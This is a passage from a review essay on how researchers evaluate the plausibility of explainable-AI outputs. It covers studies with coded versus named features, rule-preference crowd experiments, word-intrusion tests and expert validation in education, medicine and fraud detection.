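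The groups differed in more than whether they saw names. The coded group's instructions said that a neural network had combined education, age and many other factors into features A and B. People may defer more readily to an unexplained mixture than to an ordinary feature whose name they can't see. The coded group also saw decimals where the other group saw words and years. Only the group with names answered questions about education, age and income before starting, which may have brought their beliefs about these topics to mind.

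Even on a subject as familiar as income, only 70 of the 136 people who saw names held both beliefs that Chen and colleagues had assumed. The other 66 would have found different explanations surprising. Researchers who use agreement to measure plausibility therefore need to first ask participants what they believe, as Chen and colleagues did in this experiment.

### Family trees with and without names

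Chen and colleagues measured whether people went along with an AI. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*) measured whether people could apply a set of rules, which is closer to Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the same experiment and a second one.

The rules were short logic programs of the kind that some machine-learning systems produce. Each program defined a family relationship called p. One of them began with this rule:

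*X is p of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y.*

Three more rules covered the other combinations of mothers and fathers, so p meant "grandparent". The other programs defined "grandfather", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". Participants also saw a family tree and a list of who was whose mother or father.

The relationship being defined was called p in every version, but the words used to define it were meaningful in half of them. One group of participants saw "mother", "father" and ordinary first names. The other group saw q1 and q2 instead of mother and father, and two-letter strings instead of first names. Each participant also saw two of the four programs with an extra relationship, p1, which meant "parent" and made some definitions shorter. The program for "great-grandparent" needed eight rules without p1 and three with it.

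Participants answered seven questions about each program, such as whether Bill is p of Bob. They also said what they thought p meant, before or after these questions. The 78 participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

Average scores on all four programs were higher with meaningful names. The estimated advantage was 1.55 points out of seven for "grandfather" (p = 0.03) and 1.12 points for "great-grandparent" (p = 0.069, just above the usual threshold). The advantage for "grandfather" depended on whether the program included the extra relationship. Schmid and colleagues report no significant effect for the other two programs. They conclude that meaningful names make programs easier to understand, which is probably right, though the evidence is modest.

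In an earlier trial, 16 computer science students at Imperial College London took a paper version of the test. Thirteen answered every question correctly, and names made no visible difference, though a difference would have been hard to see with so many perfect scores. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the effect of names depends on expertise.

These results partly support the concern that people may score low on a label-free test only because of the codes. On some programs, the codes may have lowered the scores of participants with moderate experience by a point or more out of seven. The concern applies less to high scores, since participants achieved them despite the codes.

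### Applying a rule without recognising it

The question about the meaning of p separates two abilities that a simulation score does not. The table shows how many students named each relationship correctly, and compares the scores on the seven questions of students who named it correctly with those of students who named it incorrectly. It leaves out the few who gave no name.

| Relationship | Correct names (of 78) | Average score, correct name | Average score, incorrect name |
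|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relationship answered more questions correctly. Once they realised that p meant "grandparent", they could look for grandparents in the tree and ignore the rules. Some of the students in London had written names next to the codes before answering, so they apparently did this without prompting.

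But Muggleton and colleagues point out that students who are better at working through the rules may also find it easier to recognise what the rules describe. In Osnabrück, students who had to name the relationship first did not generally score higher than those who named it last. This is some evidence against the idea that naming a relationship makes the questions easier.

The scores in the last column matter most for label-free tests. The 46 students who gave the wrong name for "grandfather" still averaged more than five correct answers out of seven. They could apply the rules reasonably well while being mistaken about what the rules described, which is what Pinto and Paquette mean by surface-level understanding. The rules for "ancestor" were harder to apply this way, perhaps because the definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). "Ancestor" also came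 last, when students may have been tired.

Most students who saw the codes q1 and q2 still described p in terms of family relationships, although a few used more abstract descriptions, such as "X and Y are connected via an internode". A tree in which two kinds of link lead down to each member looks a lot like a family tree. Schmid and colleagues could detect this interpretation because they had asked participants what p meant.

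None of this tests plausibility, because every program was a correct definition of an ordinary relationship. To test it, the researchers could have called the relationship "grandfather" on the screen and given some participants a definition that counted aunts as grandfathers. Those who saw "mother" and "father" in the rules would have noticed that something was wrong, while most of those who saw q1 and q2 could only have applied the definition.

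### Grandparents disguised as chemistry

The second experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* reused the "grandparent" rules but presented them as invented chemistry. The relationship was called "exothermic", a real word for reactions that give off heat, but its definition had the same structure as "grandparent". The participants were 43 other students from Osnabrück.

One group of 22 students first saw positive and negative examples and tried to work out the rule themselves, but only one succeeded. Muggleton and colleagues left this student out of the scores, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. Their average rose to 5.24 after they saw the rules that a machine-learning program had found from the examples. The second group saw the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, which is not significantly different from 5.24.

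Muggleton and colleagues wanted to show that a learning program can teach people a rule they can't find on their own. Their result also shows how much a familiar meaning can help. The students had all known what a grandparent is since childhood, but they failed to find the same structure in a list of chemical facts. The unfamiliar setting was a much smaller obstacle once they could read the rules.

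This supports using fictional tasks to study whether people can follow an explanation. It provides little evidence of how much the family words would have added, because no group in this experiment saw them.

### When meaningful words make no difference

Replacing codes with real words does not always help people learn. Murphy and Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning*, compared three kinds of invented category. The first had meaningless features. The second had meaningful features that were unrelated to each other. The third had features linked by common knowledge. An invented example is an animal that has thick fur, stores fat and lives on ice.

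People learned the third kind best. When the features were unconnected, it made little difference whether they were meaningful. In a further experiment, Murphy and Allopenna used a category whose features all came from one topic but were otherwise unrelated. It was as hard to learn as the category with features from different topics. Meaningful words apparently helped only when people could see why the features belonged together.

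The gaming patterns could differ in the same way. With names, the expert's pattern about hints and guesses describes a student who wants the answer without the work. A pattern that the network picked up by coincidence might be a dozen familiar phrases that don't form a coherent description. If Murphy and Allopenna's result applies here, names would make the expert's pattern much easier to learn but help little with the coincidental one. A test that used codes instead of names would not show this advantage. However, Murphy and Allopenna's participants had to learn categories, while Pinto and Paquette's could look at the patterns throughout.

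Connected features also had a disadvantage. People who learned the connected categories did not distinguish frequent features from rare ones when they judged how typical each feature was. Murphy and Allopenna suggest that these people had learned a general theme instead of the details. A teacher who reads a sensible gaming pattern might also remember that it is about abusing hints but forget which features it requires. She would find the explanation plausible and still make mistakes in a simulation task.

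Kaplan and Murphy (2000), in *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge*, found that people learned categories more easily even when only one feature in six was related to what they already knew. Participants could therefore still use some of the prior knowledge that researchers meant to exclude if a test keeps even one or two feature names, or a column of values that anyone would recognise as body temperature.

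### Familiar content in logical puzzles

In the experiments on categories, people had to learn something. Psychologists have also studied how familiar content affects people who already have a rule in front of them. The best-known example is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. *Which cards must you turn over to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?*

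The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only those two cards could combine a vowel with an odd number. Most people get this wrong, and many choose the even number. Far more people succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer, a cola, an age of 25 and an age of 16. They know to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

The two versions have the same logical form, so a low score on an abstract test doesn't prove that people would fail with familiar content. But the drinking version also involves a rule that people can break, and psychologists disagree about whether familiarity or the search for rule-breakers makes it easier. Restoring the names in a counterfactual question about v07 might therefore help much less than using the drinking rule does.

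Familiar content can also cause reasoning errors. In the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing roses with cats makes the mistake obvious. In what psychologists call belief bias, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and to reject a valid one when they don't.

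Belief bias suggests that even people who read an explanation may answer from their beliefs, so feature names would raise scores on sensible explanations and lower them on absurd ones. If half of the answers come from the explanation and people's beliefs correctly predict the model's output only two times in ten, the earlier formula for expected scores gives 60 per cent with names and 75 per cent with codes.

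Researchers could use this difference as an indirect measure of plausibility. They would give the same questions to one group with names and to another with codes. A lower score with names would suggest that the model conflicts with what people believe. However, careful participants would apply an absurd rule as accurately as a sensible one, so their scores would not show whether the rule is plausible. The difference would also include any benefit from names being easier to read than codes.

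## Simplified tasks that keep the labels

Pinto and Paquette simplified the task and also hid the feature names, so either change could explain why their questionnaire can't measure plausibility. If simplification alone were the reason, a short online task that kept the names would have the same problem. Several researchers have run such tasks, and in most of them the participants' answers depended on what the names meant.

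### Choosing between two rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of if-then rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Learning programs had produced the rules from data on four subjects. One pair about mushrooms said roughly this:

- *If the gills are broad, the stalk is smooth above the ring, there is one ring and the spore print is brown, then the mushroom is edible.*
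- *If the mushroom smells of anise, then it is edible.*

The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases and were right about equally often, so there was little statistical reason to prefer either. The researchers wanted answers based on common sense, so they chose topics that ordinary people could follow but couldn't check from memory.

Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strong preference for one rule) to +2 (strong preference for the other), with 0 for no preference. A dictionary definition of "plausible" stayed on the screen. To qualify, they had to pass a quiz that included some pairs where both rules were the same except for the order of their conditions, so "no preference" was the right answer. The five experiments used 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

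The first experiment tested the common assumption that people favour short rules. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Rule pairs | What the rules predict | τ | τ after questions about "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | A country's rate of traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Cities | 36 | Quality of life in a city | 0.20 | −0.03 |
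| Films | 32 | Whether a film gets good ratings | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | Whether a mushroom is edible | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer short rules on any subject, and they significantly preferred long ones for cities and mushrooms. The mushroom figure comes from only ten pairs, so a few odd rules could have strongly affected it.

Some participants may have preferred long rules because they misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups. Similarly, a rule about "English-language films and films released in 2010" can seem to cover more films than one about English-language films alone, although it covers fewer. In the second experiment, people first had to answer questions that tested whether they understood this use of "and". The preference for long rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The questions also changed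 who took part, since the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms.

People could still see an explanation's length if codes replaced the feature names, so a researcher could mistake a preference about length for a judgement of plausibility. Codes might even reverse that preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to comprehend when the subject was labour relations, which they knew something about, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses, which they didn't know about.

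### What made a rule convincing

To test whether the content of the conditions mattered, Fürnkranz and colleagues ran separate tasks in which people rated the relevance of single conditions or properties. For example, people rated how much "Academy Award winner or nominee" would contribute to a film being rated good or bad. For the city rules, people tended to prefer the rule with the more relevant conditions. The correlation was 0.29 for the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 for its most relevant condition.

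The mushroom ratings covered whole properties, such as cap shape. Preference rose with the relevance of a rule's most relevant property (0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of its properties (−0.11). A longer rule is more likely to include one convincing property, though it usually includes some unconvincing ones too, which may partly explain why people liked long mushroom rules. For traffic, the relevance of the properties made no difference, but only six people had supplied those ratings.

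A coded version of the task could not have produced these correlations, because nobody could say how relevant v07 is to life in a city. The task was as simple as any that Pinto and Paquette used. It measured something about plausibility because people could read the conditions and the researchers asked for their opinion.

Familiarity was harder to measure. People often assume that the thing they recognise ranks higher, so they guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing, which has about four times as many. The researchers used the links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, and found no significant correlation between these estimates and preference. The links may be a poor guide to what these participants had heard of.

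In another experiment, participants also saw how many films matched each rule and what percentage of them the rule classified correctly. They now preferred rules with a higher percentage (0.24) but ignored the number of films, even when 995 films matched one rule and 55 matched the other. This preference could also appear in a task without labels.

In an earlier study of city rules by Paulheim, one of the co-authors, users gave high ratings to the rule about hosting the Olympics, to "many events take place" as a sign of a good quality of life, and to "African capital" as a sign of a poor one. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicts a high quality of life if a city has at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Fürnkranz and colleagues also report that people trust a rule more when its conditions share a theme. For example, people would accept "European Capital of Culture"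 together with many book publishers, but find it less convincing alongside many newly founded airlines. Murphy and Allopenna's participants similarly learned categories best when the features belonged together.

Judgements such as the high rating for "African capital" record what people believe. Some raters may have known the figures for particular cities, and others may have had a low opinion of a whole continent. The crowd experiments have a similar limit, since they included no experts. People who have never picked mushrooms can say which rule sounds right, but their answers are poor evidence of which mushrooms are safe to eat.

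### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A rule preference has no correct answer, but the simplified task in *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) does. People can find that answer only if they know what the words in the task mean. The task evaluates topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into topics. A topic model represents each topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word. Researchers usually read the most probable words and decide for themselves whether they make sense together.

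In the word-intrusion test, participants look for a word that the researchers have added to a topic. Suppose that the five most probable words in a topic are *film*, *movie*, *theater*, *director* and *stage*. The researchers add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, such as *consumer* from a topic about selling. Choosing a word that is common elsewhere prevents people from spotting it just because it is rare. They then shuffle the six words:

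*Which word does not belong: stage, movie, consumer, director, film, theater?*

Eight people answer each question, and the topic's score is the share who choose the added word. If seven choose *consumer*, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would give about 0.17. If the words were replaced with codes such as w14 and w03, everyone would have to guess, and sensible topics would score no better than incoherent ones.

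People can also reject a word that the model put in the topic. In one topic of mostly political words, 87.5 per cent of participants picked "taxis" as the odd one out, although the model had ranked it among the topic's most probable words. Their objection lowered the topic's score, which can't happen with a forward-simulation question. Participants didn't have to say whether they found the topic plausible, or know that a model had produced it.

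Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. People did worst on topics from the model that was generally best at predicting the words in new documents. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the model allows for related topics, so the intruder may come from a topic close to the one on the screen and be hard to spot even if the topics are good. The test also depends on general knowledge. The researchers removed names of people and places from the texts because participants in early trials would have needed too much "encyclopedic knowledge" to succeed.

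The same method might work for the gaming patterns. A participant could see the named features of one pattern with an extra feature mixed in, and try to find the extra one. The task would be easy if the pattern described a recognisable kind of behaviour, and hard if the pattern was a coincidence in the data.

Word intrusion would not have caught the asthma rule, however. The pneumonia model lowers the predicted risk for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which would alarm a doctor. If someone added "born in May" to this list, anyone could spot the intruder, because the other three are health problems. The task measures whether features belong together, so researchers need another question to find out whether they should raise or lower the risk.

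### Names that tell the reader little

Both tasks depend on participants understanding the words, but a feature can have a name and still be hard to understand. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a car's top speed. They also call a feature *human-worded* if its description uses the form most natural to its users.

| Feature | Readable | Human-worded | Understandable | Meaningful |
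|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalised horsepower | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Colour is blue: true or false | yes | no | no | no |
| x12 | no | no | no | no |

Drivers know that horsepower affects speed, but few could say whether a normalised horsepower of 0.7 is high. "Colour is blue: false" uses ordinary words, but people don't normally phrase it that way. The child-welfare staff preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". The researchers based the scheme on their projects in five fields and a review of 106 papers, but did not test how much each property helps.

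Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people to rate features directly. The features came from two datasets, one about customers who might leave a telecoms company and one for predicting from body measurements whether someone smokes. On average, about 30 people rated each feature on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores ranged from 3.52 to 4.52 for the telecoms features and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the medical ones. Even "hearing (right)" scored fairly low, perhaps because people didn't know the unit of measurement.

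The scores may be too high, since people may overestimate what they understand or not want to admit confusion. Five of the eight statements in the published example concern understanding, such as whether the rater can tell a high value from a low one. The other three concern whether the feature is important, whether the model should use it and whether doing so is fair, which is closer to what Zytek and colleagues call meaningful, so the scores combine two different qualities. "Asthma" would probably do well on all eight statements in a pneumonia model, because people know what it is and would expect it to matter, but the ratings wouldn't show what the model does with it.

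Rossberg and colleagues then trained two five-feature models on each dataset. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five highest-rated features from a slightly longer list of informative ones. For smoking, age and weight replaced Gtp (a liver enzyme) and serum creatinine. The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 75 per cent on a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. A model that used all 24 medical features reached about 83 per cent, so limiting the model to five features reduced accuracy far more than choosing familiar ones did.

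Most people learn hardly more from "Gtp" than from "v07", so a test that shows it to lay participants is partly label-free. Ratings like these would at least let researchers detect this problem before the test.

### What a forced choice measures

Rossberg and colleagues evaluated the explanations from these models with two groups of participants. One group saw two explanations of the same case, one from each model, and chose the one they understood better. The other group rated explanations one at a time on ten statements, such as "The explanation provides useful information", for a total of 10 to 50 points.

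| | Telecoms | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the explanation with better-understood features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Its advantage in individual ratings | 1.03 points | 0.08 points |

The preferences are statistically significant but the differences in ratings are not, partly because some people consistently rate more generously than others. These differences between raters accounted for 55 per cent of the variation left in the telecoms ratings and 80 per cent in the smoking ratings. A forced choice can detect smaller differences between explanations because a strict rater and a generous one can still choose the same explanation.

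This can't fully account for the results, because the stronger preference came with the smaller difference in ratings. For smoking, people chose one explanation twice as often as the other, but the raters scored the two almost the same. The two groups also answered different questions. Someone may find "age" easier to understand than "Gtp" without learning anything more useful from the explanation.

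A simple model of choice shows what a preference leaves out. Suppose that explanations A and B have plausibility a and b on some scale, and that people choose A with probability

P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

If a − b is 0.60, people choose A about 65 per cent of the time, which is close to the telecoms result. But a and b could be 3.0 and 2.4, making both explanations sensible, or −2.4 and −3.0, making both absurd. The probability is the same in both cases because the formula uses only the difference. More participants would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but would give no information about the values themselves.

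A forced choice therefore suits a researcher comparing two wordings of an explanation, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model has learned something dangerous. If doctors had to choose between "asthma lowers the risk" and "a history of chest pain lowers the risk", they would have to pick one even if they found both implausible. The "no preference" option that Fürnkranz and colleagues offered would not help much, since it could mean that both rules are convincing or that neither is. Researchers could add a "neither makes sense" option or ask for a separate judgement of each explanation.

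Researchers also need to ask why people chose as they did. Participants in the rule experiments could write down their reasons, but the published analysis leaves these comments out. A person might choose a rule because it is longer, has a higher percentage or mentions the Olympics, and only the last reason requires a feature name. The same question applies to teachers' choices between explanations.

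### Predicting the AI and making a decision

Even with familiar names, people may prefer one explanation in a simplified task and another when they have a decision to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested this with photographs of food. (A proxy task stands in for the real one, as forward simulation does.)

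In the proxy task, 183 people looked at 24 plates of food and predicted whether a simulated AI would say that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. They already knew the true percentage, so they only had to work out what the AI would do. In the second task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and smaller groups saw the recommendation alone or no AI at all. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

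One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI with ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy with similar plates | 64% | 78% if the AI was right, 63% if it was wrong |
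| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% if the AI was right, 48% if it was wrong |

From the prediction task alone, one would have concluded that people liked the similar plates more and did equally well with both explanations. In the decision task, they preferred the ingredients, although these made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

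Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but when judging a plate of food they can accept the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that many people judging the food skipped these lists, and that a demanding list may also have made the AI look more competent. This is a guess, because they did not measure how long participants spent reading.

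Explanations did help in the decision task. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendation and 74 per cent with an explanation as well. But they would also have been right about 74 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

In the prediction task, participants also judged plausibility directly by saying, after each plate, whether the AI had based its decision on appropriate examples or ingredients. Some explanations contained obvious mistakes, such as identifying apples and beets as avocados and bacon. Yet when the examples or ingredients were wrong, people still answered yes about half the time (47 per cent for similar plates and 50 per cent for ingredients), even though they could see the food, read the names and knew enough to object. A test with labels can therefore still miss many errors if people don't look closely.

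A third study suggests how much attention matters. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made them think harder. With so few participants this could be chance, but it matters for anyone who interviews people about explanations. The expert who went through the gaming patterns aloud for Pinto had to think about each one, but a teacher in the middle of a lesson might never look at them.

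## Asking people with domain knowledge

Crowd workers can say whether a rule about cities sounds right, but judging an explanation of pneumonia risk or student behaviour requires knowledge of the subject. Researchers can ask experts what they think of an explanation, compare it with answers that experts gave beforehand, or have experts use it in their ordinary work. Few studies do any of this. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. Of these, 43 per cent did not validate their explanations, 37 per cent only compared them with published literature, and 11 per cent involved clinical experts.

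### One expert, thinking aloud

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask an expert who understands the features. Pinto and colleagues planned to do this in a think-aloud interview about gaming the system. They also wanted the expert's overall opinion of the model, including whether it could contribute to theories of learning.

An expert's spoken reasons are useful as well as her verdicts. If she rejects a pattern because she has misread it, the researcher will probably notice from what she says.

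The expert accepted the majority of the patterns. Pinto notes that these were missing from the model that an earlier project had built from an expert's knowledge, and sees this as a sign that interpretable models can help researchers make discoveries. However, "majority" is imprecise. If the expert saw all 132 patterns of the 2025 network, they could have accepted anywhere from 67 to 131.

There was also only one expert, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed. Someone who has studied gaming for years can probably think of a story for many sequences of hints and wrong answers, including meaningless ones. Researchers could check for this by adding patterns that the network never learned, which they could make by moving the marks around at random while avoiding impossible combinations. If the expert accepted 80 per cent of the real patterns, her approval would be informative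 if she accepted only 20 per cent of the invented ones, but would mean very little if she accepted 75 per cent of them. The published plan does not mention such a control.

Even a well-founded approval does not show that a pattern works. When Pinto and Paquette ran the 2025 network on new clips, an expert had coded only 32 per cent of the flagged clips as gaming. For the 13 patterns from the earlier project, which an expert had helped to write, the figure was 31 per cent.

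### Distance from an expert's list

Pinto and Paquette had already compared the patterns by computer and found that none of the 132 learned patterns matched any of the expert's 13. The average distance between them was 13.5 changed cells, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Only three pairs came close, at distances of 3 and 5.

Some of the distance comes from how Pinto and Paquette prepared the patterns. Some of the expert's patterns have two or four actions instead of three, so they added a blank action to the short ones and cut the long ones to their first or last three actions. They acknowledge that the expert might no longer regard a shortened pattern as gaming. The network's patterns differ from each other by 12.9 changes on average, so they are nearly as far from one another as from the expert's.

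The expert in the interview still accepted most of the learned patterns. These two results are compatible because the number of changed cells doesn't depend on what the cells mean. The table compares one of the expert's patterns with two invented ones.

| Pattern | First action | Second action | Third action | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | asks for help, is searching for the last hint | wrong answer | wrong answer, similar to the previous one | – |
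| Longer version | as above, plus two more features | as above, plus two more | as above, plus three more | 7 |
| Student who learns from a hint | asks for help, takes time to read the hint | correct answer | correct answer, first answer on a new step | 8 |

Every clip that matches the longer version also matches the expert's shorter pattern, so an expert who accepts the shorter pattern has the same reason to accept the longer one. The last pattern describes good studying, yet it and the longer version are almost equally far from the expert's pattern, and both are closer to it than the average learned pattern is.

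Longer versions can't explain most of the expert's approvals, though. A pattern with 12 marks and one with five would be 17 changes apart if they shared no marks, and each shared mark reduces the distance by two. An average distance of 13.5 therefore means they share about two marks.

A better explanation is that the list was incomplete. On new clips, the 13 patterns detected only 53 per cent of the cases that an expert had coded as gaming. People often recognise more than they can write down as rules, so valid patterns could easily be missing from the list. Pinto and colleagues planned the interview because they expected that distance alone could not separate such patterns from nonsense.

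### Overlap with the features an expert marked

Where an explanation is a list of features, researchers can count how many of them an expert also chose. Suppose that a doctor marks five features that should matter for a pneumonia patient: age, asthma, breathing rate, urea nitrogen and cancer. The explanation lists age, asthma, urea nitrogen and heart rate. Three features are on both lists, which gives three possible scores:

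- Precision, the share of the explanation's features that the doctor marked: 3/4 = 0.75
- Recall, the share of the doctor's features that the explanation includes: 3/5 = 0.60
- Overlap, the shared features divided by all the features on either list: 3/6 = 0.50

All three measures count asthma as agreement, but the doctor marked it because it makes pneumonia more dangerous, while the model subtracts points for it. If a feature counts only when its direction also matches, precision falls to 2/4, recall to 2/5 and overlap to 2/7, or about 0.29.

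*NEURON* (2026) presents a system that writes explanations of clinical predictions. Its developers compare each claim in an explanation with written clinical thresholds, guideline rules and the expected direction of the risk. A claim that agrees scores 1, partial agreement scores 0.6 and a neutral mention scores 0.5. Once the rules are written, scoring doesn't require an expert. But a long explanation can collect half marks for statements that are unobjectionable but teach doctors nothing.

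Some researchers use recall alone. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that checked only whether an explanation contained all the evidence clinicians considered significant, and ignored any extra variables. This suited the study's aim of producing short explanations that left out nothing important. But recall would not detect a strange extra feature, so an explanation that listed all 46 pneumonia features would get a perfect score.

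An overlap score is also hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanations of models that triage patients from short written cases, in which the researchers had planted sentences containing clinical warning signs. Depending on the method, 48 to 56 per cent of the words the explanations ranked highest came from those sentences, compared with about 33 per cent for a random ranking.

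The researchers left out cases that the model had classified wrongly. In its online catalogue of evaluation metrics, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, passes on similar advice to use only cases where the model is both correct and confident. This is meant to keep the model's mistakes from lowering the explanation's score, but it also removes the cases in which an expert's objection would be most useful.

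### Educators who trusted an altered explanation

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) combined answers collected beforehand with direct judgement. They trained neural networks to predict, from records of students' video and quiz use, who would pass a university course. They then interviewed 26 university educators in technical subjects, the first five as a pilot.

Each of the other 21 imagined teaching one of two similar courses. Before seeing any explanation, they chose the features they thought best indicated passing and failing. Then they saw three explanations, labelled M1, M2 and M3, and said which they agreed with most. Two came from LIME and SHAP, widely used programs that estimate how much each feature influenced a model's prediction. The researchers had falsified the third by switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The researchers repeated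 the procedure for the second course. The table shows how many educators preferred each explanation, calculated from the published percentages.

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, with classroom teaching | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the falsified explanation 12 times out of 42. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked it about 14 times. Only three of the 21 educators preferred the same method for both courses.

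Swamy and colleagues conclude that the educators had different beliefs about what makes students succeed, and that each trusted whichever explanation matched their own beliefs. This is likely, but the evidence is weak. The features that educators had picked at the start agreed with their preferred explanation in only about 26 per cent of cases, which supports the conclusion only if the figure was even lower for the explanations they rejected.

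The display may have been part of the problem. A bar showed that time spent on videos mattered for passing or for failing, but not whether more time or less was the good sign, and some educators found this hard to grasp. A teacher who reads that video time is a sign of failing can think of students who hardly watch, or of students who watch everything twice because they are lost. Both readings are sensible, so she would have no reason to object if the bar were moved to the other side. The doctor could reject the asthma rule because it made a definite claim, but feature names are of little use to an expert if the explanation does not show how the feature affects the prediction.

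The educators still found the results stimulating. Eighteen of the 21 came up with at least one idea for improving a course, such as shorter videos or easier quiz questions before the difficult ones. Most of these ideas would be reasonable whether or not the explanation was accurate, so the number of ideas is not evidence that the explanation was plausible.

In a 2025 thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy takes the educators' disagreement as a reason to move from programs like LIME and SHAP to models that are interpretable by design, as Pinto and Paquette did. In a later study in the thesis, 56 teachers evaluated explanations from such models.

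### What clinicians agree about

Several recent studies have asked clinicians to rate explanations, and how much the clinicians agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten heart specialists and general physicians each reviewed three patient cases with four kinds of explanation. They rated a SHAP overview of the whole model 4.5 out of 5, statements about what would change the risk 4.2, and LIME explanations 3.1. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they were rating clarity and usefulness, and doctors can agree that a chart is easy to read without considering whether it is medically right.

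The four clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), all specialists with at least ten years of experience, had a harder task. For each of 50 patient episodes, they compared two explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and judged which showed better reasoning about medical concepts and which was easier to act on. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.04 for reasoning and 0.18 for ease of action. They then judged which explanation was more faithful to the model, and their agreement was −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

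The researchers attribute the clinicians' disagreement to small differences between the explanations, which left many close calls, and to habits such as how readily a clinician declares a tie. They therefore report which method the clinicians preferred overall. An overall preference can be real even when raters disagree about single cases, but a hospital cannot use it to identify which explanations to worry about.

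Experts' ratings can also depend on presentation. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts compared several ways of displaying SHAP results for a system that analyses clinical text. They preferred charts of symptoms with a short written summary to charts and heat maps of single words. Ratings of fit with clinical intuition followed the same pattern as ratings of interpretability. Grouping words into symptoms may let doctors judge whether the reasoning makes sense, or doctors may give a display they like higher marks on every question.

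### Fraud analysts at work

The third approach is to watch experts use explanations on the job. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with an online retailer whose model gives each purchase a fraud risk score from 0 to 1,000 (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, AAAI 2024). Purchases with mid-range scores go to human analysts, who approve them, reject them or pass them to a senior colleague. All three of these analysts took part in the study.

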